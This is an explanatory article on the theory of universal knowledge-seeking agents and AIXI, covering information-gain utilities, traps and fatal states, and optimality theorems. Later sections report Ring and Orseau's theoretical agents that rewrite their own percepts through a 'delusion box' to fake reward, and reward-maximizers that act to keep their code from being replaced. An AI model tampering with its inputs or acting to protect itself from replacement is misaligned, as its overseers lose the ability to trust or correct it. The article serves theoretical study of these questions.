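# Universal knowledge-seeking agents and the exploration of possibly fatal states

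## What is a universal knowledge-seeking agent?

A universal knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker whose only goal is to learn how its world works. It receives no rewards. It is called "universal" because it starts with some degree of belief in every hypothesis about the world that a computer program could express. It then picks the actions from which it expects to learn the most. The French computer scientist Laurent Orseau developed the model in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's earlier model of an agent that maximizes reward in an unknown world. Both models assume unlimited computing power, and theorists use them to study ideal learning and action under that assumption.

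### The agent and its environment

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. In settings with rewards, a percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history $h_{<t}=a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ records all actions and percepts before step $t$. The agent cannot see the environment's inner state, so the history is the only information it has. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.

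An environment, written $\nu$, is also a rule. It takes the history and the latest action and gives each possible percept a probability, $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. In a deterministic environment, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. In a stochastic environment, even an observer who knows the rule cannot always predict the next percept with certainty. The rule may depend on the whole past, and the environment need not have a finite number of states or ever restart. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an environment where the reward is 1 whenever the agent's action correctly names the current step number as prime or composite, and 0 otherwise.

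This picture places the agent's reasoning outside the world it acts on, which is not true of any real machine or animal. Even so, the agent is not immortal. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Orseau pointed out that the agent's sensors and limbs can belong to the environment even if its mind does not. Such an agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its sensors and limbs, after which it receives no information and its actions have no effect.

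### Beliefs about an unknown world

The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, the set of hypotheses it considers possible, and a weight $w(\nu)$ for each hypothesis that expresses how strongly it believes in it. Its prediction of the next percept is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by current belief. Theorists call this average the Bayesian mixture and write it $\xi$:

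$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept, divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it:

$$w(\nu\mid h_{1:t})=w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

Suppose the agent can press a button next to a lamp. One hypothesis is that the lamp lights at every press, and the other is that it lights at random, half the time. The agent gives the first a weight of 3/4 and the second 1/4, so the mixture probability of light is 7/8. If the lamp lights, the weights become 6/7 and 1/7. If it stays dark, the first hypothesis's weight drops to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. For the same reason, every hypothesis has to start with a weight above zero. Aslanides (2016) remarks in *AIXIJS*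 that the one strong assumption in this scheme is that the true environment is in the class.

The starting weights still need a source. For the class of all computable environments the usual choice is the universal prior,

$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of his university course, credits the idea to a combination that Ray Solomonoff made: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations, Ockham's preference for simple ones, Bayes's rule for updating and Turing's account of what a program is. His example is the pair "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds found until 2020 are green, and thereafter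 blue". Before 2020 no observation could separate the two. The second takes a longer program, so it gets less weight, but it does not get zero.

### Measuring what a percept teaches

Two quantities from information theory turn "learning" into a number. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution $p$ is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely:

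$$\mathrm{Ent}(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution, $p$, lies from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is never negative. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With base-two logarithms, both quantities are in bits.

The information gain from a percept is the change it makes in the agent's weights. It can be measured as the drop in the entropy of the weights, or as the divergence of the new weights from the old. The two measures can differ widely on a single percept. In the lamp example, the agent's beliefs start with an entropy of 0.81 bits. Light lowers the entropy by 0.22 bits, but the divergence is only 0.05 bits. Darkness lowers the entropy by 0.81 bits, and the divergence is 2 bits because the agent has become certain of something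 it thought unlikely. Averaged over the two outcomes with the mixture's own probabilities, both measures equal 0.29 bits. The two averages are always equal, provided every possible outcome yields a percept.

Aslanides derives an equivalent expression that shows more clearly where information comes from. The expected gain from an action is the average divergence of each hypothesis's predictions from the mixture's predictions, weighted by the agent's belief in each hypothesis. An action is therefore informative to the extent that hypotheses the agent still believes possible disagree about its result. If they all make the same prediction, the agent learns nothing from the action, even if they all predict a coin toss. An agent already certain that the lamp is random faces one bit of entropy at every press and learns nothing. The three standard knowledge-seekers (Square, Shannon and Kullback-Leibler)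 differ in which kind of uncertainty they value.

### Planning for reward: AIXI

An agent that plans ahead must weigh later rewards against earlier ones. A discount function gives each step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights must have a finite sum. If $\Gamma_t$ stands for the total weight from step $t$ onward, then the value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is its expected discounted reward,

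$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big]$$

Cohen and colleagues note that without the division by $\Gamma_t$, the value of every policy would shrink to zero over time, so all policies would look equally good in the limit.

Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Its effective horizon is the smallest number of steps $H$ after which at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains, so that $\Gamma_{t+H}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma_k=0.99^k$, 99 per cent of the weight falls within the next 459 steps, whatever the agent's age. With weights of $1/k^2$, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to the agent's age.

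Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* begins with the easier case in which the agent knows the true probabilities $\mu$ and only has to maximize expected reward under them. AIXI is the agent that results when the mixture over all computable environments takes the place of $\mu$:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi},\qquad w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

To choose an action, AIXI in effect works through a tree of possible futures. For each action, it considers every percept that might follow, then every action it could take next, and so on. It averages over the percepts using $\xi$ and assumes that it will take the best action at each of its own turns. Because $\xi$ adjusts to each imagined percept, the calculation already includes the benefit of learning. AIXI therefore values the information from an experiment at exactly the extra reward it expects to gain by making better choices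 later.

### Traps, and what counts as acting well

Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake. Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that video games are like this, since a program that loses a game just goes back to the start. The assumption fails for a robot that can drive off a cliff, because the robot can't try again afterward.

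A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. Some traps still offer choices, just as a prisoner with a life sentence can spend the days well or badly. In a fatal state, either the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives or the interaction ends. The class of all computable environments includes worlds with every kind of trap, so a universal agent can never assume ergodicity. An action it has never tried will be harmless under some of its hypotheses and fatal under others, and all of them may fit the history so far equally well.

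The standard test of an agent in this general setting is asymptotic optimality. It demands that in every environment $\mu$ of the class the agent's value should approach the best value available, $V^*_\mu$. In the strong form, with probability 1,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The weak form requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot-machine arms, which pay out with probability 2/3 and 1/3. The probability that a strongly optimal agent pulls the better arm must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep pulling the worse arm forever, as long as it does so more and more rarely.

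The best value $V^*_\mu$ depends on the history $h_{<t}$, so the test compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current position, however it got there. If the agent has fallen into a trap, the benchmark drops too, and an agent at the bottom, in Cohen and colleagues' phrase, "is (finally) acting optimally". Where some choices within the trap are still better than others, the agent must learn to make the best ones. In a fatal state every policy has the same value, so a dead agent passes the test perfectly whatever its policy. Aslanides concludes that asymptotic optimality is a poor measure of performance in worlds with traps, which seems right for anyone who cares whether the agent survives.

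### From reward to knowledge

AIXI's planning works even if the numbers it maximizes are not rewards. One can replace $r_k$ in the value formula with $u(h_{1:k})$, where $u$ is any bounded function of the history, and leave the rest as it is. The result is a general utility agent, which computes its utility from what it has done and perceived instead of receiving a reward from outside. Ring and Orseau used this scheme in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* to compare four agents that share a design and differ only in their utility and in how they weigh the future. One maximizes reward, one pursues a fixed goal, one scores a point for each percept it predicts correctly, and the last, the knowledge-seeker, tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The knowledge-seeker's goal is nearly opposite to the predictor's, because it learns most where its expectations fail and the predictor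 does best where nothing surprising happens.

Orseau gave two reasons for taking the knowledge-seeker seriously as a model of intelligence. The first is that it is autonomous. It has a built-in goal, whereas AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its task by handing out rewards. He described the agent as halfway between Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which only observes, and AIXI, which acts to gain rewards. The second reason is that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behaviour because it stops exploring too soon. A reward-seeker always has to decide whether to use what it knows or look for something better. Orseau said in the interview with MIRI that for a knowledge-seeker "exploration is exploitation", so it does not have to choose between them.

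Orseau saw another advantage in knowledge-seeking: an agent that controls its own inputs can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would write into its own sensors. Ring and Orseau had argued this with a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it. A reward-maximizer uses the box to keep its reward at the maximum. The ideal knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, which only hides the part of the world it has yet to learn about. Orseau thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal immune to such faking, though he said he was not certain.

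The underlying idea is older than universal agents. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, built a learner that chose sequences of actions to maximize expected information gain. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) groups their method with the later knowledge-seeking agents. Orseau added the universal class of hypotheses. His 2011 agent worked properly only in deterministic worlds, but Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, extended the approach to worlds that involve chance.

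By removing reward, Orseau also removed the most obvious way to make an agent careful, which is to penalize broken limbs or reward each day of survival. A pure knowledge-seeker would treat such a signal as one more percept to predict. Its only reason to stay alive is to keep learning, and what happens at the edge of a fatal state may be among the things it knows least about.

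## How do the Square, Shannon and Kullback-Leibler agents measure knowledge?

All three knowledge-seeking agents plan as AIXI does and differ from it only in the utility they assign to a percept. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA base this utility on how improbable the percept was, whereas KL-KSA bases it on how much the percept changed the agent's beliefs. The two approaches are nearly equivalent in deterministic environments but can lead to opposite choices in stochastic ones, because an agent learns nothing from many improbable events.

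### Three utilities and their averages

To keep the formulas short, let $\xi(e)$ stand for the mixture's probability of percept $e$, given the history and the chosen action. Let $w(\nu)$ be the agent's belief in hypothesis $\nu$ before the percept arrives, and $w(\nu\mid e)$ its belief afterward. The utilities are

$$u_{\text{Square}}(e)=-\xi(e),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e)=-\log_2\xi(e),\qquad u_{\text{KL}}(e)=\mathrm{Ent}(w)-\mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot\mid e))$$

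The agent plans with the averages of these utilities under $\xi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{Square}}]=-\sum_e\xi(e)^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{Shannon}}]=-\sum_e\xi(e)\log_2\xi(e)=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{KL}}]=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

The agents take their names from these averages, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The first two follow at once when one multiplies each utility by $\xi(e)$ and adds up. The third takes a few steps, which Aslanides sets out in his thesis. Writing out the two entropies gives

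$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{KL}}]=\sum_e\xi(e)\Big[\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\log_2 w(\nu\mid e)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)\Big]$$

Bayes' rule states that $\xi(e)\,w(\nu\mid e)=w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$. Substituting this into the first term turns it into

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2 w(\nu\mid e)$$

The second term does not depend on $e$. If every hypothesis gives its percepts a total probability of 1, one can put the factor $\sum_e\nu(e)$ into that term without changing it. The two terms then combine:

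$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{KL}}]=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

By Bayes' rule again, the ratio of new belief to old is $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{KL}}]=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

The weights in the result are the beliefs held before the percept arrives. Aslanides and colleagues print $w(\nu\mid e)$ here in their survey, which looks like a slip, since the average already runs over every $e$. The middle step relies on the earlier assumption that a percept always arrives. If some hypotheses allow the interaction to end, the probabilities sum to less than 1 and the two sides can differ.

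A single percept can have negative utility for KL-KSA. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of hypothesis A over hypothesis B and runs a test that gives the correct answer nine times in ten. If the test points to B, the agent's beliefs move to fifty-fifty and their entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. The utility of that percept is −0.53, even though most people would say that the agent had learned something. A result that points to A has a utility of about 0.37 bits. The agent expects the first outcome with probability 0.18 and the second with probability 0.82, so the test's expected utility is 0.21 bits. Expected utility is never negative, because it is a weighted sum of divergences, so the chance of a result with negative utility doesn't deter the agent from running the test.

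The drop in entropy over ten steps is the sum of the drops at each step, so a discovery counts only once. Surprise also adds up across steps, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Leike warns that over an infinite future, either sum may fail to converge unless the agent discounts later steps or, for information, starts from a prior with finite entropy.

The universal prior fails that last condition. Program weights shrink too slowly with length for the entropy sum to converge, so the agent starts with infinite entropy, and a decrease from infinity has no definite size. The belief-weighted divergence is finite at every step when there are finitely many possible percepts, which makes it the safer definition for a universal agent.

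### Why surprise can stand in for learning

The mixture probability of a percept has two ingredients:

$$\xi(e)=\sum_\nu \underbrace{w(\nu)}_{\text{uncertainty}}\;\underbrace{\nu(e)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Aslanides uses these labels to explain when the simpler agents work. The first factor is the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and the second is the randomness the world would have if a given hypothesis were true.

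If every hypothesis in the class is deterministic, $\nu(e)$ is either 0 or 1, and $\xi(e)$ is the total weight of the hypotheses that predicted $e$. When $e$ occurs, it refutes the others, whose total weight is $1-\xi(e)$. This is the Square utility plus one. As long as every step yields a percept, the added constant doesn't affect the agent's choices, so Square-KSA picks the actions by which it expects to refute the most weight. Shannon-KSA measures the same event on a logarithmic scale. A percept predicted by half the weight is worth one bit, and one predicted by an eighth is worth three. In a deterministic class, a percept can surprise the agent only if it refutes hypotheses to which the agent gave weight.

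With stochastic hypotheses this link breaks. Splitting the logarithm in the formula for KL-KSA and rearranging gives an exact account of the difference:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)+\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

The left side is the expected utility of Shannon-KSA, and the first term on the right is that of KL-KSA. The last term is the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In the earlier example of the lamp that lights either always or half the time, the next press has an entropy of 0.54 bits. Of this, 0.29 bits is information about the lamp and 0.25 bits is noise, but Shannon-KSA values the press at the full 0.54. In a deterministic class, the noise term is zero for every hypothesis, and the two agents have the same expected utility for every action, provided a percept always arrives.

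Four simple cases show how much the measures can differ. The numbers are expected utilities for a single step, with the Shannon and KL values in bits.

| What the agent is about to observe | Shannon | Square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A percept it already knows for certain | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| An unknown but fixed binary fact | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A toss of a coin it knows to be fair | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Noise it knows to be uniform over 256 symbols | 8 | −1/256 | 0 |

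In the first row $\xi(e)=1$, so the logarithm is zero and the square is one. In the second row, two hypotheses with equal weight predict opposite answers. The mixture gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so the Shannon value is one bit and the sum of squares is $1/4+1/4$. The answer rules out one hypothesis, so the agent also gains one bit of information. In the third row, the agent's only remaining hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The mixture probabilities are again 1/2 and 1/2, but the outcome doesn't change the agent's beliefs. The last row repeats this with 256 equally likely outcomes, which gives $\log_2 256=8$ bits of entropy and a sum of squares of $256\times(1/256)^2$.

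The second and third rows are identical for Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA. The mixture assigns the same probabilities in both cases, so no utility that depends on $\xi(e)$ alone could distinguish an open question from a coin toss. To tell them apart, an agent has to compare the predictions of the individual hypotheses in the mixture, as KL-KSA does.

The difference grows over time. After one look at the binary fact, the agent knows it, and the second row turns into the first. The coin stays in the third row forever. Over a hundred steps, Shannon-KSA can expect one bit in total from the fact and a hundred bits from the coin. Aslanides shows how to exploit this against both of the simpler agents by adding a source of uniform noise with a large enough alphabet, such as a detuned television. Watching it gives the agent more surprise than it could gain by exploring. If each page of a library held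 seven bits of unknown facts, either agent would still prefer the 256-symbol noise at every step. In his simulations, both agents got stuck on a noisy tile. They could have left at any time, so this was not a trap in the strict sense.

KL-KSA also watches a noisy screen for a while, because a universal agent begins with some belief that the flicker hides a pattern. As the simpler pattern hypotheses fail, the hypotheses that still carry much weight predict a random screen, and the expected gain falls toward zero. Aslanides relates Shannon-KSA to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "curiosity learning", in which a learner gets its utility from progress in compressing its observations. But pure noise cannot be compressed, so such a learner soon stops making progress on it, and in this respect it seems closer to KL-KSA.

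### Rare percepts

Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA also treat rare events differently. The Square utility always lies between −1 and 0, so even the most surprising percept scores less than one unit above a certain one. The Shannon utility has no upper limit: a percept with probability 0.001 has a utility of about 10 bits, and one with probability $2^{-100}$ has a utility of 100 bits. Aslanides observes that the two utilities follow nearly the same curve, apart from a constant, for percepts with a probability above one half, and diverge as the probability falls toward zero.

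Shannon-KSA has less reason to seek improbable percepts than its utility function suggests, because it plans using expected utility, which weights each percept's utility by its probability. A percept with probability 0.001 has a utility of about 9.97 bits, but it contributes only $0.001\times 9.97$, or about 0.01 bits, to the expected utility of an action. The contribution of any single percept, $-p\log_2 p$, is largest at a probability of about 0.37, where it is only 0.53 bits. An action has high expected utility only if it has many possible outcomes, each of them unlikely. With $n$ equally likely percepts the Shannon value is $\log_2 n$, the highest possible for any distribution over $n$ percepts. If the agent's sensors can register only finitely many percepts, its expected utility per step is therefore bounded, even though the utility of an individual percept is not.

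Square-KSA soon gains little from additional possible outcomes. Going from 2 equally likely outcomes to 256 raises its expected utility from −0.5 to about −0.004, and going on to a million adds less than 0.004. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA can therefore disagree even in a deterministic class, where both seek real knowledge. Suppose one action splits the agent's hypotheses into two halves of equal weight, while another has one outcome predicted by three quarters of the weight and 25 others predicted by 1% each. Square-KSA prefers the first action, at −0.5 against −0.565, while Shannon-KSA prefers the second, at 1.97 bits against 1. KL-KSA agrees with Shannon-KSA here because the class contains no noise. An agent that values information in bits will thus accept a large chance of learning little for a small chance of greatly narrowing its beliefs.

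### What the optimality theorems cover

Each agent has an optimality theorem in which success is measured by the agent's own utility. Aslanides states that Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments. Orseau proved this kind of optimality for his 2011 agent under a condition on the horizon function, which sets how far ahead the agent looks at each age.

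Restricting the result to deterministic worlds makes sense because, in a stochastic world, noise can surprise an agent without adding to its knowledge. An agent that watches static forever may be maximizing surprise perfectly well, so better planning cannot fix the problem.

Orseau and colleagues designed KL-KSA for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior over it, with all computable stochastic environments as the main case. They showed that it does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It is less clear from later accounts how widely its strong asymptotic optimality holds. Aslanides states that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal in "general environments". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, attribute strong asymptotic optimality to both the Shannon and the KL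 agent, but only in the class of deterministic computable environments. Both accounts support the narrower claim. For stochastic environments, the better-attested result is about what KL-KSA learns to predict.

All these theorems describe ideal agents that no computer could run exactly, but Leike and Hutter prove that for finite horizons a program can approximate near-optimal versions of the Shannon and KL agents. The program keeps revising its proposed action and eventually settles on a good one, although no one can tell from its output when it has settled.

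### Learning about actions not taken

A reward-seeker such as AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. Suppose it finds a steady reward behind the left of two doors and decides that the right one isn't worth trying. Its forecasts for the left door become accurate, while those for the right door stay close to its prior. AIXI's design doesn't guarantee that it will ever correct them.

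KL-KSA learns about both doors. Leike and Hutter describe this as learning to predict the results of counterfactual actions, meaning actions that the agent could take but does not. The reason lies in the formula for expected gain. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\pi$ any policy the agent might follow for the next $m$ steps, and $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ the true and the predicted probabilities of what it would then experience. The expected gain from following $\pi$ is a sum over all hypotheses in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as the term for the truth:

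$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}\;\ge\;w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi})$$

If the agent's forecast for some policy is badly wrong, and its belief in the true environment has not vanished, that policy has a substantial expected gain. KL-KSA always follows the policy with the largest expected gain. If the prior has finite entropy, the total the agent can expect to learn over its lifetime is finite, so the largest expected gain must shrink toward zero, and the expected gain of every other policy must shrink with it. Bayesian updating keeps the weight of the true environment from approaching zero, so the divergence on the right must vanish for every $\pi$, including policies the agent never follows.

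In the example, the agent does not have to open the right door if it can learn what is behind it another way, such as by looking through a window. Opening the door still has a positive expected gain as long as the agent's leading hypotheses disagree about the room and nothing else can resolve the disagreement. The agent may delay opening it while better sources of information remain.

An agent can learn to predict in this sense without identifying the true environment. For every refuted hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue on some date, there is another with a later date, so Aslanides notes that the agent's beliefs never settle on a single hypothesis in the most general classes. The theorem requires only that the hypotheses that still have weight agree closely about everything within the agent's horizon.

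In another way it is more than most tasks need, because KL-KSA values a bit about the pattern on a wall as highly as a bit about where the floor ends. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) proposed a measure that takes the structure of rewards into account. He showed that exploring enough by this measure is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality in the reward-seeking sense. A pure knowledge-seeker has no rewards by which to rank its questions, so it can value one fact over another only by how much each would change its beliefs, including by leading to further facts.

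The guarantee about untaken actions also depends on the history. It covers only the policies that the agent can still follow from its current position, not those that an irreversible step has ruled out. If the right door locks permanently while the agent is on the left, the agent may no longer be able to observe anything about the contents of the right room. If so, the expected gain from that room is zero, and the agent satisfies the theorem without ever learning what was there.

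## Why did the designers expect knowledge-seekers to avoid traps?

The designers expected knowledge-seeking agents to avoid traps they already understand, because an agent would learn nothing from such a trap and, once inside, could no longer learn about the rest of the world. An agent that cares only about learning therefore has a reason to stay out, even without a penalty for entering.

### What a known trap costs

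The formula for expected information gain, which Aslanides and colleagues write as a belief-weighted sum of divergences, puts an exact value on entering such a trap. Suppose that all the hypotheses the agent still believes possible make the same predictions about life in the trap, whatever the agent does there. Then $\nu^{\pi}$ equals $\xi^{\pi}$ for every policy $\pi$ that begins by entering, and

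$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi})=0$$

Noise in the trap doesn't change this, as long as the hypotheses agree about it.

For example, an agent might be in a building with an open shaft and ten dark rooms. Each room hides an independent yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely. The agent knows that if it falls down the shaft, it will see only darkness from then on. It gains ten bits by visiting every room and none by jumping straight away. If it jumps after three rooms, it gives up the other seven bits. Discounting doesn't reverse this ranking, because even if an impatient agent values tomorrow's bit at a hundredth of today's, it still gains more by visiting the rooms than by jumping.

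Being unable to return does not in itself deter a knowledge-seeker. If the shaft were instead a one-way door into a library that holds fifty unknown facts, an agent with time for sixty visits would tour the ten rooms first and then enter the library, gaining all sixty bits. The library counts as a trap because the agent can never leave, but once the agent has finished with the rooms, it can only learn more by entering.

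Orseau and colleagues reported in 2013 that KL-KSA "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps". This must depend on what the agent believes beforehand, though their abstract doesn't state such a condition. An agent choosing between two identical doors, one of which opens onto a pit, has no way to guarantee that it picks the safe one. The result makes sense when the agent has reason to think an action leads to a trap and the trap would cut off learning.

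The designers seem to have cared about traps mainly because traps interrupt exploration. In a talk summary printed in the Dagstuhl seminar report *Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013), Orseau gave AIXI's incomplete exploration as the reason for designing the new agent, KL-KSA.

### Knowledge and prediction

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said that he and his co-authors had shown that the knowledge-seeker "would give no value" to jumping into a trap in which it observes the same thing whatever it does. He warned against taking "seeking knowledge" to mean learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that goal might jump into the trap, because its predictions would then be perfect.

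An agent can make its future more predictable either by learning about the world or by moving to a simpler part of it. Suppose it has a thousand steps left and can either walk through a town where every step reveals a new yes-or-no fact or lock itself in a blank cell. An agent that scores a point for each correct prediction expects about 500 points in the town and 1,000 in the cell. KL-KSA expects to gain 1,000 bits of information in the town and none in the cell.

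KL-KSA stays out of the white cell because its utility function rewards changes in belief, not the accuracy of the final forecast. The theorem about untaken actions can't explain this choice, because it covers only the actions still open to the agent, which all have the same known result in the white cell.

The other two knowledge-seekers, Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA, lack this protection in a world with noise. If the cell contained a television showing static, both would choose the cell over the town, even knowing that they could never leave.

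*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) makes a similar objection to the claim that occupancy-maximizing agents, which aim for high entropy in their distant future, will try to stay alive because death ends variety. The experiments supporting this claim model death as a state with zero entropy for the rest of time. In a more realistic physical model, dying breaks down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, which leads to much higher entropy. Death then "ought to be attractive" to these agents unless they start with some distinction between themselves and the world. The objection would also apply to Shannon-KSA if the disorder still reached it as percepts. It does not apply to KL-KSA when the agent expects the disorder, because the agent then learns nothing from it.

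### The delusion box

The delusion box of Ring and Orseau resembles a trap that an agent builds for itself. It sits between the agent's sensors and an "inner" environment. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation and passes on the result:

$$o_t=d_t(o^{\mathrm{inner}}_t)$$

At first, the program $d_t$ leaves observations unchanged. An agent that sets it to always show the same picture has put itself in the white cell, although it can still change the program later.

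For the reward-maximizer, Ring and Orseau worked out when the temptation wins. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the reward it expects per step without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the agent can write itself a reward of 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore turns to the box no later than the point where

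$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 gives in once it is more than two-thirds sure. The goal-seeker uses the box to write the shortest series of observations that would satisfy its goal, and the predictor uses it to produce a series it can easily predict.

The knowledge-seeker in the paper is the early, deterministic kind. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all the environments that fit the history $h$, and only its utility at a fixed distance into the future counts. It therefore tries to refute as much weight as possible by then. Using the box can refute all the environments that have no box, but it cannot distinguish between environments that have one. If the environments with a box have a combined weight of a thousandth and the true one has a weight of a billionth, an agent that always uses the box can never reduce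 the remaining weight below a thousandth. To get closer to a billionth, it has to observe the inner environment. Ring and Orseau concluded that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use" the box, which still allows it to experiment with the box occasionally.

The argument relies on the agent knowing what its own program will output, so it would not apply to real noise. Orseau conceded to MIRI that one could well call the 2011 agent's addiction to noise a form of self-delusion.

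### An agent that can lose its own code

Ring and Orseau then dropped the assumption that the agent is immortal. They placed its program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it, while an infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever program is there. The agent effectively dies when something replaces its code with a program that no longer pursues its goal, such as their "simpleton", which performs the same action forever.

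For comparison, the designers defined a survival agent, which scores 1 for every step at which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as it expects exploration to help it survive, and in some environments it stops exploring. Suppose one of its two actions deletes its program for one step before the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident that this will happen each time, it never takes that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would not find out.

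The reward-maximizer can use the delusion box to give itself the maximum reward forever, so the only remaining threat to its reward is losing the code that operates the box. Ring and Orseau argued that under simplified conditions, in which the simpleton is the only possible replacement, the optimal reward-maximizer behaves exactly like the survival agent. The predictor behaves in nearly the same way, but it faces what they called a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the world to avoid danger, and it makes prediction errors while gathering that information.

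The designers argued that the knowledge-seeker "cannot be reduced to a survival agent". They used a simpler agent that scores a point whenever its input differs from its prediction. If something replaces this agent's code, they assume, its input becomes a predictable 0 and it scores nothing more. The agent must therefore stay intact to score, but that is not enough, because an intact agent also scores nothing in a world it can predict perfectly. (The paper attaches these two claims to the wrong logical arrows, but the wording makes the argument clear.) A survival agent could achieve its goal by staying in a safe, empty room forever, whereas a knowledge-seeker would leave once it had learned all it could there.

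This difference also limits how careful the knowledge-seeker will be. Ring and Orseau wrote that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", and that it tries to survive so it can keep pursuing its goal. They did not calculate how much learning it would give up for a given gain in safety, and their argument does not rule out the agent taking a large risk to make a large discovery.

Ring and Orseau were open about their standard of proof, calling their claims "statements" and the support for them "arguments" rather than "theorems" and "proofs", though they gave proofs where they could. The survival argument uses a surprise-seeking agent as a stand-in, so it applies to a real knowledge-seeker only by analogy. The assumption that a dead agent receives a predictable 0 also matters. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* criticizes the same kind of modelling choice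 in the work on occupancy-maximizers.

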